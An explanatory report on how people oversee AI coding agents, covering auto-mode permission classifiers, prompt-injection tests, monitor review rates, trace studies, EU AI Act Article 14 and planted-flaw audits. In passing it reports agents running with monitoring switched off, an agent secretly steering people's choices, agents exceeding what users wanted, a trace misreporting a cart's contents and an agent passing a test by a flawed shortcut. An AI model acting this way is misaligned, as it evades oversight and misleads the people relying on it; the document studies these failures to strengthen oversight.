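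The experiment probably underrates how well users review commands when they have something to lose. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and somebody whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas harder cases depend on what the user meant. In an earlier test, the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It has since strengthened the classifier but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

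The company's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurred in each mode overall. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each were harmful and flagged. If the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. The comparison is also limited because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

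Outside firms ran some of the other tests. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

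Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer runs, and it advertises that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but a gap of 89% to 13.6% is too large for that interest to explain. Auto mode is very probably safer than approving requests by reflex, though nobody has shown that it is safer than a careful reviewer. It is also safer than no check, and a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission requests switched off.

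### Permitting an action and correcting the work

The engineer who moved the billing records approved actions, such as running a command on the database, and corrected the work when the agent began to round off fractions of a cent. Auto mode takes over much of the approving. It would probably not have caught the rounding, because a change to the calculation is an ordinary edit to a file inside the project, which the classifier doesn't examine.

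Automatic approval may indirectly make correction more or less likely. Each permission request gave the engineer a reason to look at the screen, and she might have noticed the rounding while approving something else. But she would have more attention for the calculation if she didn't have to approve dozens of harmless commands. Experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more often and also interrupt more often, so people who stop approving each action can still correct the work.

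*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes errors that no permission check would catch. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing coding agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

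The scientists discovered this by auditing, which means examining the work after the run. Auditing can be slow. In a separate study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to identify the two cities, among US presidents' birthplaces, that were farthest apart. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take nearly half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

Monitoring, or checking the work during the run, leaves less time to think. Ryo relied on a few signs that the analysis still made biological sense. A walking fly's left and right legs move alternately, so if their lines on a graph rise and fall together, something has gone wrong. But some errors don't show up this way. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph still looks plausible.

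Passi and Singh use "steering" only for guidance and limits that people set before the run. Members of the laboratory disagreed about how much guidance to give. With a minimal prompt, the agent had to choose its own method, and in a small experiment it did slightly worse. A detailed prompt supplied intermediate steps and helper programs, but the project's supervisor worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the test. The detailed prompt also cost more to run, which Ryo hadn't expected.

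This is fieldwork with one team, so it can't show how often agents make such mistakes. The scientists were also testing the agents, so they may have checked more than researchers with a deadline would. Passi and Singh go beyond their evidence when they write that agents will always need human oversight. But the fly example shows why checking the answer may not be enough, since the same method could have given a wrong result with another set of flies.

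### Finding errors in the agent's steps

Many agents display a trace, a record of their steps and their stated reasons for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help people find errors. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could correct the agent. The final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. The participant whose pizza order was wrong had read in the agent's trace that it had added three items to the cart and believed this, but the cart contained only two.

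The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People found the most errors with a summary that set out what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable, so a sensible plan evidently reassured them even when the agent had carried it out badly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (Hedges' *g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are rough, and the true effect on accuracy could be a useful improvement or none at all. The confidence result matters for designers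 because users who like a display and work faster with it may still miss the same errors.

### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) write in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention is the bottleneck for what the company's agents can produce. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

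Technical staff cannot read everything that agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports the study's estimate that one person reading 250 words a minute would need 424 hours to read a week of agent output in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours, and a full eight-hour day of reading would cover about 2% of the output.

Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of an agent's output is presumably intermediate work that a test or a short summary can replace. But the estimate shows that people have to choose what to read, and agents don't help much with that choice. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, links this to an old problem in cognitive systems engineering: a machine without a good model of what people are doing can't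 determine when to interrupt them.

It is less clear how much waiting slows the work. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for people causes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. In Apollo Research's quotation from the study, waiting for human input makes up about 80% of the sessions themselves. If the quotation is right, removing every wait would make a session at most five times as fast (1 / 0.2). If the figure is a share of delays, the gain can't be calculated without knowing how long the delays were. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

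Employees have responded by building agents that sort other agents' requests or review their output. This saves attention, but a person may then see only what another agent passes on.

### How little the safety reviewers see

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November report from Apollo Research, that AI companies are handing over their research to agents, including the job of reviewing other agents. In their summary, they report that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, a figure they inferred from several company documents.

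For Anthropic, Pistillo and colleagues start from a report that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of these after AI models have filtered and summarised them. They also quote Anthropic's September measurements, in which one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is at least a hundred times smaller than the 0.01% in the summary. For OpenAI, they infer from a March report that monitors escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review.

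But the summary's wording is too broad. The body of the report makes clear that these percentages cover only dedicated safety reviews. They leave out engineers who read an agent's code before using it or stop an agent that has misunderstood them. In SWE-chat's public coding sessions, users interrupted or objected in about half of all turns, and these percentages would not include any of those interventions. The Anthropic figure also covers only the company's most-used internal platform and combines numbers from two documents that may describe different weeks.

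The report's warning about a backlog has a similar problem. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags and calculate that people who review 50 a week would need years to clear them. At that rate, it would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years. But at 100,000 flags a week, 5,000 is about eight hours of ordinary traffic, and AI models already filter out some of these flags before anyone reads them. The danger would come from thousands of cases that still needed human review after filtering.

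In the summary, Pistillo and colleagues also infer from Claude's growing share of AI-led research that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. Later in the report, they write that people still set the general direction and make the most important decisions about whether to proceed.

Their evidence on response times is more direct. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours before it was stopped. A company that measures only how quickly it detects a problem could therefore overrate its control, because an agent may still be able to act while a person reviews its behaviour.

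### When a small share is enough

The share of activity that people read is a poor measure of oversight, because a small random sample can reveal a common fault. If 1% of sessions have a fault that reviewers can recognise, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300), whether the company ran a hundred thousand sessions that week or a hundred million.

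Random samples are much worse at finding rare faults. If one session in 10,000 is dangerous, the same sample will include one only about 3% of the time. Automated monitors are better suited to finding rare faults because they can examine nearly every session and don't get tired. People can then concentrate on the suspicious sessions. Based on auto mode's results, a company could reasonably expect this arrangement to catch more faults than thousands of people approving commands by reflex would.

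Reviewers who read only the sessions a monitor flags can't tell what it missed. If 40 of 50 flagged sessions turn out to be harmless, they have learned about the monitor's false alarms, but not about the sessions it didn't flag. They would also need to read a random sample of those.

The reviewers might also miss problems. The real detection rates aren't public, but if, for example, monitors flagged 90% of dangerous sessions, the AI filter passed on 80% of those and people recognised 90% of what reached them, the company would catch about 65% overall (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic hasn't extensively tested how well its AI summaries and human reviewers work, and OpenAI hasn't yet set reliability standards for the people who review its agents. Monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they monitor. In one case, OpenAI's agents launched work with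 monitoring switched off.

Agents can also stop and ask, as Waymo's cars do. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so people can be attentive when the question is worth answering. But an agent that frames the question can influence the answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent was secretly promoting. They don't give the rate without an agent's influence, so their account doesn't show how large the effect is. An agent also can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, so the one that used a single fly had no reason to stop.

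### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include ones that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain products. In proportion to the risk, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
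- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it when necessary
- intervene or stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

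Article 14 requires more than a person with a stop button, and its list has much in common with Passi and Singh's view that people can intervene usefully only if they know the system, can observe it and have some control over it. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could offer every control on the list and still have overseers who miss most errors. The nurses who followed misleading predictions could have disregarded them at any time, and a warning about automation bias might not have helped them recognise which predictions were wrong.

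The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member governments have since backed moving the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the change to Claude Code's default mostly falls outside Article 14 regardless of when the rules take effect.

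### Withdrawing steering in stages

Companies could begin by logging what the person noticed at each intervention, what she changed and what would probably have happened otherwise, rather than only counting interventions. After a few hundred entries, the company could see which corrections a test or a standing instruction might replace, and which depended on something only an employee knew. Passi and Singh also want organisations to secure access to the relevant logs before adopting an agent, so that they don't have to rely on the vendor's goodwill after a failure.

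A log can't record an error that everyone missed. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, and measuring how many both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. US airport security already inserts images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray displays. This is one of the better proposals because it measures what oversight is supposed to achieve, though Apollo has an interest in the idea because it already runs such tests on AI monitors. Reviewers who suspect a test may catch more flaws than they usually would, and the company has to make sure no planted flaw reaches a real product.

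Planted flaws would also give reviewers practice. Clinical studies disagree about how much skill people lose after working with AI, but reviewers who almost never see a real error have little chance to learn what one looks like. A company could also have its engineers do some tasks without an agent, though this takes time and nobody has established how much practice is enough. The problem may be greater for beginners. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and Hochstein points out that senior engineers were once junior ones. If fewer people learn to do the work, fewer will eventually be able to correct it.

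With good logs and planted flaws, a company could phase out human steering and measure the effects. It might start with work that is easy to undo, such as drafts and test code, and keep reviewing a random sample of runs. Before each stage, it would set the failure rate at which it would bring people back. Anthropic also introduced automatic approval in stages, first as an option, then as the default for individuals and teams, with large businesses to follow. Those stages depended mainly on the type of customer, though the harm from a mistake depends more on the task.

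The random reviews are essential because removing human reviewers can make failures seem less common. Suppose 2% of runs contain a serious error. If reviewers check every run and find 80% of the errors, the company records a failure rate of 1.6%. If it then stops checking and learns of only 30% of the errors through complaints, the recorded rate falls to 0.6%. The agent hasn't improved, but a manager who looked only at the recorded failures would conclude that removing reviewers had worked and remove more.

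A clean record also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a company checks 300 random runs thoroughly and finds no serious errors, the true failure rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, it would need about 30,000 clean runs. A company can gather that many for routine code changes, where a mistake usually takes an afternoon to fix, but not for decisions it makes a few times a year, such as whether to release a new model. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will reserve for humans and to report any that an agent makes anyway. They would also test whether the people in charge reject deliberately flawed proposals, since a person who approves whatever an agent recommends is also leaving the decision to the agent.
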